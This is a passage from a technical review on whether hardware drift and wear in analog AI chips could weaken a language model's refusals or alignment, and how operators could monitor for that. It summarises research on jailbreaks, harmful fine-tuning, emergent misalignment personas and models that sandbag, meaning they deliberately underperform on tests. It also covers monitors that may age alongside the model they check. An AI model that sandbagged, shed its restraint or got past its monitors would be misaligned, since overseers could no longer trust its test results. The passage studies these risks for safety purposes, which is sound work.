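| Programming noise × 2, Phi-3-mini | 0.5 | Average ability fell to 34%, where guessing would give about 24% |

In both sets of experiments, a model is nearly useless once random errors reach about half the size of its weights. The experiments provide much less evidence about refusals at an error level of 0.16. LLaMA2-7B stopped refusing one harmful prompt at some level between 0 and 0.25, so ten years of drift could leave that refusal intact or break it.

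The results for Qwen2.5-7B are slightly less reassuring. Chen and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, so converting their figures requires guessing the typical weight. If it is 0.02, Qwen's refusals stayed perfect up to 0.05 on this scale, which is less than the spread after a single day. Its coding score fell by about a tenth at 0.15 and by half at 0.25.

This comparison is only an illustration. It assumes one device per weight, errors that are independent between devices, and a correction that removes the average drift exactly. It also treats drift, which changes large weights more than small ones, as equivalent to noise that does not depend on a weight's size. Sharing each weight between two devices would reduce the ten-year figure from 0.16 to about 0.11, and using the newer PCM cells that barely drift would reduce it much further.

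Drift also adds to errors that the chip already has. Independent errors combine as squares, so programming noise of 0.25 and a drift spread of 0.16 give

√(0.25² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.30

By this estimate, a chip with that much programming noise already has most of its ten-year error on the first day, so a test at deployment would cover most of the damage.

However, this seems too optimistic given the simulated year of drift. Phi-3-mini's ARC-Challenge score fell from 82% to 59% over that year, far more than we would expect from a rise from 0.25 to 0.30. The simulation used a fuller model of PCM, in which read noise and drift depend on the stored value. Errors that follow a pattern may do more harm than independent errors of the same size.

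Stuck devices could use up the margin faster than drift. If a fraction p of the weights, chosen at random, become zero, the size of the change is about √p, which is 0.10 for 1% of the weights and 0.32 for 10%. If the largest weight is four times the typical one, 1% of weights stuck at the maximum gives a change of about 0.41, roughly where LLaMA2-7B lost fluency. No one has checked whether a few large errors affect refusals in the same way as many small ones.

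### Changes that are not random

A basin describes what happens in most random directions. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction and found that even a short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. Wear is very unlikely to follow that direction, because a model has billions of weights and nearly all random changes miss it.

Unlike random noise, training changes a model's weights in a particular direction. Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on ten harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from almost zero to 90%. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples, it refused far less often but kept its abilities in math, coding and general knowledge. That training caused the sharpest separation between safety and ability in any of these experiments.

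In chips that keep learning in place, training can move the weights out of the safety basin with a much smaller total change than wear would need, and accuracy tests might not detect it. Even ordinary training data can do some harm. Chen and colleagues found that training Qwen on a general set of instructions moved its weights in a direction where the basin was narrower. Adding refusal examples to the training data helps. When Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA2 on 100 refusal examples mixed with 100 harmful ones, its attack success rate stayed close to zero.

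Random changes can also make a model more resistant to some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its refusals. Some jailbreaks depend on the model's exact weights. Peng and colleagues found that four of six known jailbreak prompts worked on LLaMA2-7B, but some slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted them much better. An old chip might therefore resist an attack designed for the original weights but answer a plain request that the original model refused. An attacker could respond by designing prompts that work on many perturbed versions.

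### Equal scores, different answers

The best evidence that a model's answers can change while its score stays the same comes from compressed digital models, which store each weight less precisely or leave some weights out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compression turned some right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form answers, even when their accuracy was similar to the originals'.

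*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) made 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy. In half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The most extreme case was a model with 7 billion weights on a test of 198 questions. Compression made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct, so the score stayed the same even though a third of the results changed. The model's published description could truthfully have listed no change in accuracy. An exact tie is more likely on such a short test, and the comparison came from the noisier part of the data.

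Refusals can change in the same way. *SafeStart* (2026) reduced the number of specialist parts that mixture-of-experts models use for each word, which is normally only some of them. In one setting, 56 prompts began to get harmful answers and 42 stopped getting them. About a fifth of the roughly 470 results changed, but the rate of harmful answers rose by only 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. In another setting, 102 prompts began to get harmful answers and 37 stopped, and the rate rose by 13.8 points. Only 3 of those 102 answers were garbled.

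Drift will change a model by a different amount than compression or switching off experts does. To find out whether an aged chip has begun to answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, an operator would have to keep the original answers and compare them one by one with the new ones.

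## Whether wear produces a broken system or one with different aims

Random wear is very unlikely to give a model a new aim. It is more likely to make the model worse at everything, or to remove a restraint that training added. A new aim is more plausible in a chip that keeps learning in place, because its learning rule steers the changes. No one appears to have looked for any of these outcomes on an aged analog chip, so the evidence comes from digital models and small learning circuits.

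### Three outcomes

Suppose an analog chip runs a chatbot that gives medical advice. After several years, it might have changed in one of these ways:

| Outcome | Ability tests | Harmful requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General incompetence | Low scores | Useless or garbled answers | Errors with no common purpose |
| Loss of a trained restraint | Near-normal scores | Useful answers it used to refuse | Normal answers |
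| Coherent pursuit of a different aim | Near-normal scores | Depends on the aim | Fluent answers that serve the new aim |

A single answer may not show whether wear has broken the system or changed its aims. If a chatbot invents a drug dose, it may have lost the relevant knowledge or it may be deceiving the patient. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate such cases in models that have had extra training. The benchmark covers eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, hostility to humans and hallucination, and counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent. It also measures ability and refusals.

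Hallucination is still hard to classify, because a loss of knowledge also causes it. Fluent hostility to humans is harder to explain as incompetence, but it isn't enough to show that the system is pursuing an aim, which would have to appear across many situations and over time.

### The random-direction argument

A model with n weights can change in n independent directions. If a random change has length r, the squares of its components along n perpendicular directions add up to r². By symmetry, each square averages r²/n, so the typical component along any one direction chosen in advance is r/√n.

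With 100 weights, that is a tenth of r. Phi-3-mini has about 3.8 billion weights, so it is about r/62,000. In the earlier drift example, the spread between devices after a year amounts to a random change of 14% of the weights' norm. Along one chosen direction, such as one that would make the model deceive its users, the weights move by about

14% / √3,800,000,000 ≈ 0.0002%

of their norm.

Training moves the weights much further along its own direction than random drift does. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far each training stage moved the weights of several open models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, moved them by 0.01% to 0.1% of their norm. That is roughly 40 to 400 times as far as a year of random drift would move them along the same direction. DPO also changed the models' next-word probabilities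 378 to 22,570 times as much as a random weight change of the same size.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, moved the weights by about 15%, nearly as far as the year of drift did. But fine-tuning's changes all help the model match the examples, while random drift doesn't push the model toward any particular behavior.

Drift could still do harm. In one model with a billion weights, DPO moved the weights by 0.085% and had 1,452 times the effect of a random change that size. For small changes, the effect grows with the square of the change's size. A random change of 14% is about 164 times as large as the DPO step, so its effect on the outputs would be about 19 times as great as DPO's (164²/1,452). A 14% change is well beyond the range where the formula applies, but the estimate suggests that drift could outweigh the effects of alignment training without reversing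 them, and the damage would look like incompetence or lost restraint.

The argument also assumes that few directions lead to a new aim. If a million independent directions did, the drift's combined component along them would be about 14% × √(1,000,000/3,800,000,000), or 0.2% of the norm, which is more than a typical DPO step.

### How often random changes find something useful

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested whether useful changes to a model's weights are rare. Gan and Isola made 1,000 randomly altered versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and measured their accuracy on math and reasoning tasks. Many altered versions of the larger models beat the original on some task. Those that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, so the paper calls them specialists. Gan and Isola also made up to 5,000 altered versions of a model,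 kept the 50 that did best on sample problems and combined their answers to new problems by vote. This raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy on a number puzzle from 10.8% to 63.6%.

The gains have a simpler explanation than specialists in math being common near a model's weights. If they are common, specialists in deception might be too. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each version of a model a fixed random preference for some words over others. On a set of math problems, selection and voting then raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they changed the weights. Varied answers, selection and voting were enough to produce the gains, although the paper does not rule out useful structure near the original weights.

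Each old chip is a single random draw, made without selection or voting, and most draws are unremarkable. An operator who kept only the best-scoring chips in a large fleet would introduce selection, but for test scores rather than aims.

### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

Training can produce something closer to a new aim with surprisingly little material. Domingues and colleagues recount the original finding of emergent misalignment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and sometimes argued for wiping out humanity.

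Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, traced the effect in Qwen2.5 models to a direction in the models' internal signals. They call this direction a misalignment persona and found signs of it even before the models had learned to follow instructions. Damage could therefore, in principle, give a model a new aim by amplifying a persona that is already there.

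Control tests suggest that random damage rarely gives a model different aims. With the persona direction added to another model's signals, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the persona direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. These tests changed the models' signals, not their weights, so they are only indirect evidence about drift.

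Drake and Eberstadt also distinguish the erosion of alignment from the strengthening of the persona. They fine-tuned versions of an instruction-tuned model on secure or insecure code, and all of them moved back toward the model's state before alignment training. Most still gave almost no misaligned answers. Only a low-rank update (a change confined to a few patterns) trained on insecure code strengthened the persona, and it made 3.4% of answers misaligned. A model can apparently lose much of the change made by alignment training without becoming malicious. The experiment did not test refusals, so some of those models may still have lost restraint.

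The effect is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data, such as answer length. If deliberate training produces the effect so unevenly, random drift is unlikely to produce it.

Losing a restraint can lead to wider misbehavior, though. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in narrow areas such as cybersecurity, and misalignment spread to other areas. It is unknown whether misalignment also spreads when noise, rather than training, removes the refusals.

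### The narrow safety basin

A few directions of weight change are far more dangerous than random ones. Chen and colleagues' worst-case search, described earlier, found directions that destroy every ability. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found directions that destroy safety. It defined the alignment direction as the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned base model, and found a harmful direction by fine-tuning models on harmful examples. It then measured how far a model could move along each direction before it became unsafe.

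| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.005 |

The models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction as perpendicular to it. Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin and write that perpendicular changes quickly compromise safety.

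Taken literally, the claim that changes perpendicular to the alignment direction are dangerous conflicts with the original safety basin finding, that models keep refusing harmful requests after fairly large random changes to their weights. In a model with billions of weights, almost every random change is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, so if all perpendicular changes were dangerous, almost all random changes would be too.

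The measurements are consistent with each other. Billions of directions are perpendicular to the alignment direction, and harmful training moves the weights along a few very damaging ones. Yang and colleagues say they use the perpendicular space only as an approximation, because a purely harmful direction is hard to identify. Random drift spreads across the whole space, so it barely moves the weights along those few damaging directions. If the distances in the table are relative to the size of the weights, a year of drift would use up less than a thousandth of even the smallest tolerance.

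They also report that harmful directions are closer to perpendicular than random ones, but this evidence is weak. Two random directions in a space of 7 billion weights should have a cosine similarity (zero when perpendicular) of about 0.00001. They report 0.0085 for random directions, so the comparison probably covered far fewer numbers at a time.

### Drift that follows a pattern

Real drift is only partly random, which is the main weakness of the random-direction argument. The average fall in conductance pushes every weight toward zero, which is a single direction in weight space. If a correction factor is off by 2%, the weights move 2% along that direction, almost 10,000 times as far as random drift would move them along it. This error only makes the signal stronger or weaker.

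Other patterns are harder to judge:

- **Stored value.** In ordinary PCM, low conductances drift faster than high ones, so small weights shrink relative to large ones. Every chip of the same design shares this tendency. Engineers can simulate it in advance, but any harm it did would affect the whole fleet.
- **Temperature.** If one part of a chip runs hot, the layers stored there change differently from the rest.
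- **Use.** A chip that keeps learning writes most often to the weights that its training signal changes most, so those devices wear out first.

None of these patterns is obviously connected to deception or hostility. They could still weaken refusals more than other behavior, for instance if refusals depended heavily on small weights or on one hot layer. No experiment described here tested that.

Stuck devices are less like small random noise. *Nonideality-Aware Training for Accurate and Robust Low-Power Memristive Neural Networks* (2021) classified 10.1% of the devices in one measured ReRAM-type array as stuck. If they were all stuck at zero, the weights would change by about 32% of their norm. Changes of roughly that size caused serious losses of ability in the noise experiments, so the most likely result is general incompetence.

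A faulty converter changes the weights in a more orderly way. It scales down a whole row, which is a low-rank change like the one that strengthened the misalignment persona. But low rank alone did not cause the misbehavior, because the same kind of update trained on secure code produced almost none. The harmful direction came from training on insecure code, and a broken converter has no comparable source for one.

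### Learning around worn parts

In-place learning can repair a great deal of damage. *Wave-based Neuromorphic Circuit Networks* (2026) disconnected 5% of the cells in a modeled analog circuit that classified penguins. Accuracy fell to 45%, and retraining the damaged network fully restored it. *Lock-in EP* (2026) proposes a learning method mainly to let analog hardware recover its performance without outside measurement. Continuing drift hinders learning, but *Supervised learning in physical networks* (2020) found that a higher learning rate partly offsets this effect.

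A network that relearns its task after damage may settle into a different state from the one it had before. Dillavou, Stern and colleagues (2021), in *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, built a circuit of 16 self-adjusting resistors. After losing nearly a third of its structure, the circuit relearned its task with different resistances. Even without damage, it reached a new solution each time it returned to a task it had learned before.

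Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, explain what imperfect parts do to a circuit that never stops learning. Near a good solution, its settings G change according to

dG/dt = −M(G − G*) + B

Here G* is a solution to the trained task, M describes how strongly learning pulls the settings back toward G*, and B is a small constant bias from imperfect components.

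Suppose two settings each have a bias of 0.01 units per hour. The trained task depends on the first, and learning pulls it back at a rate of 1 per hour, so it settles 0.01 units from its ideal value. The second does not affect the task, so nothing pulls it back, and it moves one unit every 100 hours until it reaches the limit of the hardware.

Dillavou and colleagues saw this in a real circuit. When they trained it on two tasks in turn, for long enough periods, its error on each task grew while it trained on the other. A precise digital simulation would have settled on a solution to both tasks. They found a training method that greatly reduces the effect.

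In the medical chatbot, weights that affect only refusals could drift in the same way if the training signal never covered harmful requests. Many weights probably affect both refusals and medical answers, which would partly protect refusals.

A badly chosen signal could actively weaken refusals. If the chip learns from users' approval, and users dislike being refused, learning will push it to refuse less. The experiments on narrow training suggest that misbehavior could then spread. This is the most plausible route from an aging chip to a system with different aims. Wear creates errors for the chip to correct, but the learning rule determines how those corrections change its behavior. The same thing could happen on a new chip, or on a digital one that kept learning.

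### Noise can also remove unwanted behavior

Random changes can remove unwanted trained behavior. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues studied sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They told five models to answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the models' weights.

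In all 15 combinations of model and test, some level of noise significantly raised accuracy. On questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking, Mistral's 7-billion-weight model scored up to about 2.5 times as high with noise as without it. Models that were trying to answer correctly improved by 7% at most. Tice and colleagues also tested one model trained to hide its knowledge unless given a password, and its best score was 2.7 times its starting score.

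The noise disrupted sandbagging (deliberate failure that was prompted or trained) before it destroyed the model's knowledge. Noise might similarly disrupt a hidden harmful behavior, so an aged chip could in principle be safer than a new one. The evidence is limited because most of the sandbagging came from a prompt, and because the researchers took the best score from many noise levels, whereas the noise level in an aging chip isn't chosen. They also warned that sandbagging learned earlier in training might be harder to disrupt.

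This result should both reassure and worry an operator. If a model hid dangerous knowledge during testing, or was trained to withhold it, wear could bring that knowledge out. The original test would then have underestimated what the model can do on the old chip.

### A limited comparison with brains

The neurons active in a brain during a familiar task can shift over weeks with little change in performance, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Dillavou and colleagues compare the drift in their circuit's settings to this. But brains keep learning, so their stability is no reason to expect the same from a chip with fixed weights.

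Brain disease can also impair conduct before memory. In the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia, people often lose inhibition, judgment or empathy while their memory is still fairly good. The disease damages particular regions, whereas conductance drift affects a whole array, so a closer match in hardware would be a failed circuit in the layers that refusals depend on. Such a failure is a reasonable worry, since Tice and colleagues cite research in which refusals in open models depended on a single direction in their internal signals.

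### Decay as a safeguard

Decay works as a safeguard only if a system loses its dangerous abilities before its restraint. The refusal experiments show that this order varies between models, so a designer cannot rely on it.

Decay offers more protection against an AI acting independently than against people who misuse one. At the per-step accuracies in the earlier math illustration (97.8% without noise and 94.8% with it), the chance of completing a 100-step task without an error falls from 11% to 0.5%. A worn system would therefore struggle to carry out a long plan alone, although checking its own work would help. It could still answer one harmful question well enough to be useful, and a person could ask again or correct its mistakes.

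A worn system keeps its passwords, network connections and control over equipment. An incompetent system with that access can do serious damage without any harmful aim.

Maintenance weakens the safeguard further. Corrections that target accuracy could keep restoring a system's abilities for years while its refusals weakened, and with a reference copy they could do so indefinitely.

Mortal computation, in which knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, comes closest to a real limit. But Ororbia and Friston want such machines to be driven by the need to persist, and they argue that awareness of a finite life motivates animals to reproduce and to try to prolong their lives. A machine built on that principle would have a reason to resist decay.

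Decay is also a poor way to schedule a shutdown, because drift is fastest at the start and worn devices can fail suddenly much later. An operator who wants a system to stop after five years would do better to switch it off on a set date.

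## Whether anyone would notice the change

An operator can easily check whether an analog chip's devices have changed, but it can take thousands of test prompts to find out whether the model running on the chip still refuses the same requests. Engineers have built tests that detect faults in analog arrays and tests that detect changes in digital language models, but no one appears to have used either kind to check whether a model on an aging analog chip has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse.

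### What an operator can watch

| Signal | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference cells (spare devices written alongside the weights) | Typical drift and the effect of temperature | Failures elsewhere on the chip |
| Test currents | The average change in an array or column | Changes that cancel out |
| Weights read back from the chip | The state of each device | The effect on behavior |
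| Fixed inputs with stored answers | Changes in the network's output | Behavior that those inputs do not involve |
| Repeated behavioral tests | The behavior itself, such as refusals | Rare failures and small changes |

Reference cells track drift well because devices of one design drift in roughly similar ways, but the cells rarely reveal failures. If one device in 100,000 has failed, a set of 1,000 reference cells has a 99% chance of containing no failed device.

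A chip that corrects its drift as Rasch and colleagues describe already measures test currents, its outputs for known inputs, to find its correction factor. An operator can record that factor and compare it with the drift law's forecast. A sudden departure from the forecast suggests a fault or a change in temperature.

Checking each column separately narrows down the location. *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (2024) describes a method that stores part of each column's expected output when the chip is written. Later, the chip uses one extra cycle to run a test input and compares the results. Changes within a column can still cancel out. Suppose the devices in the first column of the two-by-two array go from 10 and 5 µS to 9 and 6 µS. If the test puts the same voltage on both rows, the total stays the same and the test doesn't detect the change.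 But with the original inputs of 2 and 1, the column's output falls from 2.5 to 2.4 µA.

Reading back every weight avoids this problem, if the circuit allows it. A chip that can put a voltage on a single row reads one device per column in each pass, so an array with 256 rows takes 256 passes. An operator could then load the readings into a digital computer and run the refusal tests there, much as Joshi and colleagues did with image recognition. The chip would be free for its normal work during the tests, but the tests would not include errors in its converters.

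### How well fault tests work

Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, check an image network with a single test image. They adjust the image's pixels until the intact network's output scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chip later runs the same image, and they calculate

D = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

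where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the new scores. D is zero if neither has changed. If σ falls to 0.9 and μ stays at 0, D is about 0.01, far above the thresholds of 0.0001 or less that they tried.

In simulations of 1,000 chips at each level of damage, a single-input test detected 99.9% to 100% of chips with random variation in conductance. It missed some chips with isolated faults at the lowest fault rates, but for most networks it caught all of them once 0.05% of the stored values were wrong. Three earlier methods detected between 76% and 99.27% of faults. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024), which presents a similar single-input test, reports that the test image takes up 0.0123 megabytes, whereas older methods need about 0.15 to 246 megabytes.

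These rates probably overstate how well the test would work on a real chip. Ahmed and Tahoori assume that the converters do not vary, and they compare each chip with a perfect copy of the network. Their test reacts to variation of 1%, and programming noise on a PCM chip is much larger, so even a new chip would fail. An operator would have to compare the chip with its own output, recorded when it passed its safety tests, and set a threshold high enough to ignore read noise.

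Another method hides the test in ordinary inputs. Engineers retrain the network to give a particular answer whenever an input carries a watermark, then send watermarked inputs from time to time. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes this method and concludes that the field still needs more general and efficient tests. The method also trains a backdoor into the network, which is a drawback in a system whose alignment is in question.

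### Change tests for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities shift before its answers do. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to check whether an online model has changed. They send the single letter "x" ten times, request one token in reply, and average the logarithm of each likely token's probability. They then compare these averages with earlier ones:

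S = (1/k) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here k is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new averages for token i. To see whether S is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle the old and new readings together and recalculate S.

They tried this on 290 altered versions of five digital models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The alterations included extra training, random noise and deleted weights. On average, an altered model had a 91.5% chance of producing a larger S than an unaltered one. For a test with 100 algebra questions, the figure was 87.8%. At a commercial model's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the one-letter test and $332 with the algebra test.

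This test would nearly always report a change on an analog chip, and correctly so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a model's weights are the same as before, and an analog chip's weights never stay the same. The operator needs to know how large the change is and whether it matters. Plotting S against the chip's age would at least show any sudden jump.

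The same idea could give operators early warning that refusals are weakening. They could track the probability that the model begins its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal. They would see a fall from 99% to 80% and then 60% before the most likely reply changed. This method remains untested on analog hardware.

### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Suppose a chip refuses all of 300 randomly chosen harmful prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the chip could still answer about one harmful prompt in 100.

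Detecting a small change takes many more prompts. For two rounds of testing with separate random samples, the usual formula for the number of prompts in each round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two rounds. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power).

| Failure rate at first | Failure rate later | Prompts in each round |
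|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Büchel and colleagues used the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest. That is therefore enough to detect a doubling in the rate of harmful responses from 10%, but far too few to detect one from 1%, because a doubling is harder to detect when the initial rate is lower.

Sending the same prompts in both rounds can reduce the number needed. If the original failures persist and another 1% of prompts begin to fail, raising the failure rate from 1% to 2%, about 800 prompts are enough. If the original failures all disappear and a different 2% of prompts fail, the number goes back up to about 2,350.

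Each chip ages differently, so these numbers apply to every device separately. A full round for 1,000 devices would take 2.3 million prompts.

### When to test

Under the drift law, drift between two tests depends only on the ratio of their times since writing. An operator who wants equal drift between tests should therefore space them by equal ratios, such as at one day, 10 days, 100 days and 1,000 days. In the earlier drift example, each tenfold increase in time adds about 2.3 percentage points to the spread between devices. Testing each time the time since writing doubles limits the added spread to 0.7 points between tests and requires 12 tests in ten years.

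The same law is a reason to delay the first test. Measured from a first reading at 25 seconds, 70% of a chip's ten-year drift is still to come after an hour, 50% after a day and 29% after a month. A manufacturer could therefore wait a month before running safety tests on a chip. Rewriting restarts the drift in PCM, so the test schedule has to restart too.

Equal amounts of drift can change behavior by different amounts. In the simulated year of drift, Phi-3-mini's losses grew even as the drift slowed. This is a reason to make the later intervals shorter than the drift law implies.

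Wear is a stronger reason. In the earlier example of devices that last 1 million cycles on average, suppose the chip uses 100,000 cycles a year. About 0.1% of its devices would have failed after seven years and 16% after nine. The tenfold schedule has tests at 2.7 and 27 years, and the doubling schedule at 5.6 and 11.2 years, so on both schedules the collapse would happen between tests. With monthly checks, the share of failed devices would rise by at most about 1.5 percentage points between checks until it reached 10%.

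Sudden faults are an even bigger problem when the gaps between tests grow. If a converter broke on day 1,001, tests on the tenfold schedule would not find it for almost 25 years. Monthly tests would find such a fault after about 15 days on average.

A sensible plan would combine the two schedules. The chip could check its test currents and fixed inputs every day, since these checks use almost no resources. The operator could run full refusal tests at doubling intervals until day 128 and every three months after that, with extra tests after any rewrite, repair or alarm. That comes to about 46 scheduled refusal tests in ten years, or roughly 106,000 prompts per device.

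### How a change could escape notice

Some failures appear only in rare situations. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a failure, a random test of 2,300 prompts has only a 21% chance of including one. A system that answers 100,000 requests a day would receive about ten such prompts a day. Testers can do better by writing prompts for situations they already worry about, but this doesn't help with situations they haven't thought of.

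Averages over a fleet can hide a single bad device. If 999 devices fail on 1% of harmful prompts and one fails on 50%, the average is 1.05%. Testing devices individually makes one that bad easy to find, because it has only a 0.1% chance of refusing ten harmful prompts in a row. An operator with a limited budget could test every device on a few dozen of these prompts to catch severe failures, then pool the results to look for a small shift across the fleet.

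Testing many devices also produces false alarms. With the 5% limit used above, about 25 of 1,000 unchanged devices would appear to have worsened in each round. Cutting the limit to 0.1% would remove nearly all of these, but testing each device would take about 5,000 prompts instead of 2,300.

The monitor may age as well. Suppose a second model screens the first model's answers and misses 5% of the harmful ones. If the first model gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful prompts and the errors are independent, a harmful answer gets through on 0.05% of those prompts. If both models run on the same type of analog chip and fail on the same prompts, the figure could be as high as 1%. Running the monitor on digital hardware, and keeping the stored answers there, would reduce this risk.

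Chips that learn in place are the hardest to monitor because they are supposed to change. A different answer to a fixed input could come from wear or from learning, so comparing new answers with stored ones is much less useful. The operator has to judge each new answer on its merits.

### Guarantees for every change up to a given size

A formal guarantee could replace some of this testing by proving that no change in the weights up to a certain size can alter a particular answer. A network's margin is the lead of its top-scoring answer over the runner-up. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) calculates the most that the margin can change if every weight in one layer changes by up to a set amount. If the margin is larger than this maximum change, the answer stays the same.

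Later tools calculate the whole range of possible outputs. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested one on a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers and roughly 1.6 million weights. When the weights in one layer could each change by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, the tool proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their correct labels, compared with 13 for an older method. The other 31 might also keep theirs, because the tool overestimates the range of outputs. Calculation times grow quickly when the altered layer is wide or several layers change at once.

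On an analog chip, every layer changes at once and by much more. Just after the weights were written to Joshi and colleagues' chip, the typical error was 3.8% of the maximum conductance, roughly ten or more times the limit in that proof.

In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied analog circuits directly, using networks with only tens of neurons per layer. The table shows the share of test inputs that each network normally classifies correctly, and the share it provably classifies correctly for all manufacturing variation within one, two or three standard deviations (SD).

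| Network | Normal accuracy | Within 1 SD | Within 2 SD | Within 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris species | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Digits, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

The proofs took seconds, while ordinary circuit simulations took up to a day. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues say that verification can handle much larger networks, but that the variation in analog circuits becomes too large at that size for useful predictions. Their circuits keep the weights in digital registers, and two transistor properties explain most of the variation. Proofs about conductance drift would be harder because it changes each weight separately.

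Proofs about stuck devices must cover a few large changes instead of many small ones. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers a digital version of this problem, in which an attacker flips a few stored bits. Its method either proves that no such attack can succeed or identifies all the vulnerable weights. A similar analysis of an analog chip could show which devices most need monitoring.

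For language models, Chen and colleagues derive a bound for a smoothed model, one whose behavior is averaged over many noisy copies. The standard bound of this kind is

q ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here p is the share of noisy copies that refuse a prompt, q is the share that still refuse after the weights shift by δ in any direction, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 99.9% of copies refuse at first, at least 98% still refuse after a shift of length σ, but the guarantee falls to 54% for a shift of 3σ. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 84,000σ. The guarantee covers only much shorter shifts because it must hold in every direction, including the worst one.

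A weaker guarantee may be more useful. If engineers simulate 300 aged chips and all of them pass a safety test, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such chips would fail it. This holds only if the simulated chips age like real ones.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be resilient to errors and faults. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on their systems' performance after sale. Article 13 comes closest to addressing aging hardware, because it requires the instructions to state a system's expected lifetime and what maintenance it needs, including how often. For an analog chip, that maintenance could reasonably include recalibration and rewriting the weights. None of these articles specifically mentions weights that change with age.

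These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A general chatbot may fall outside both groups, so the duties might not cover its refusals.

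*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on medical devices that use AI, warns that performance may degrade after sale and says that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor it. The section on monitoring gives changes in patients, disease patterns and input data as examples of causes. Aging hardware is not among them, though the examples do not rule it out. The draft also notes that users may be less likely to spot a change when a device is part of a highly automated process.

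The guidance would not be binding even in its final form. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in applications for devices that reach the market because they are similar to existing ones. Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but if a chip slowly became more likely to give dangerous advice, people might never trace any of these to it.

According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the FDA has made finishing the guidance a priority for its 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA also asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026).

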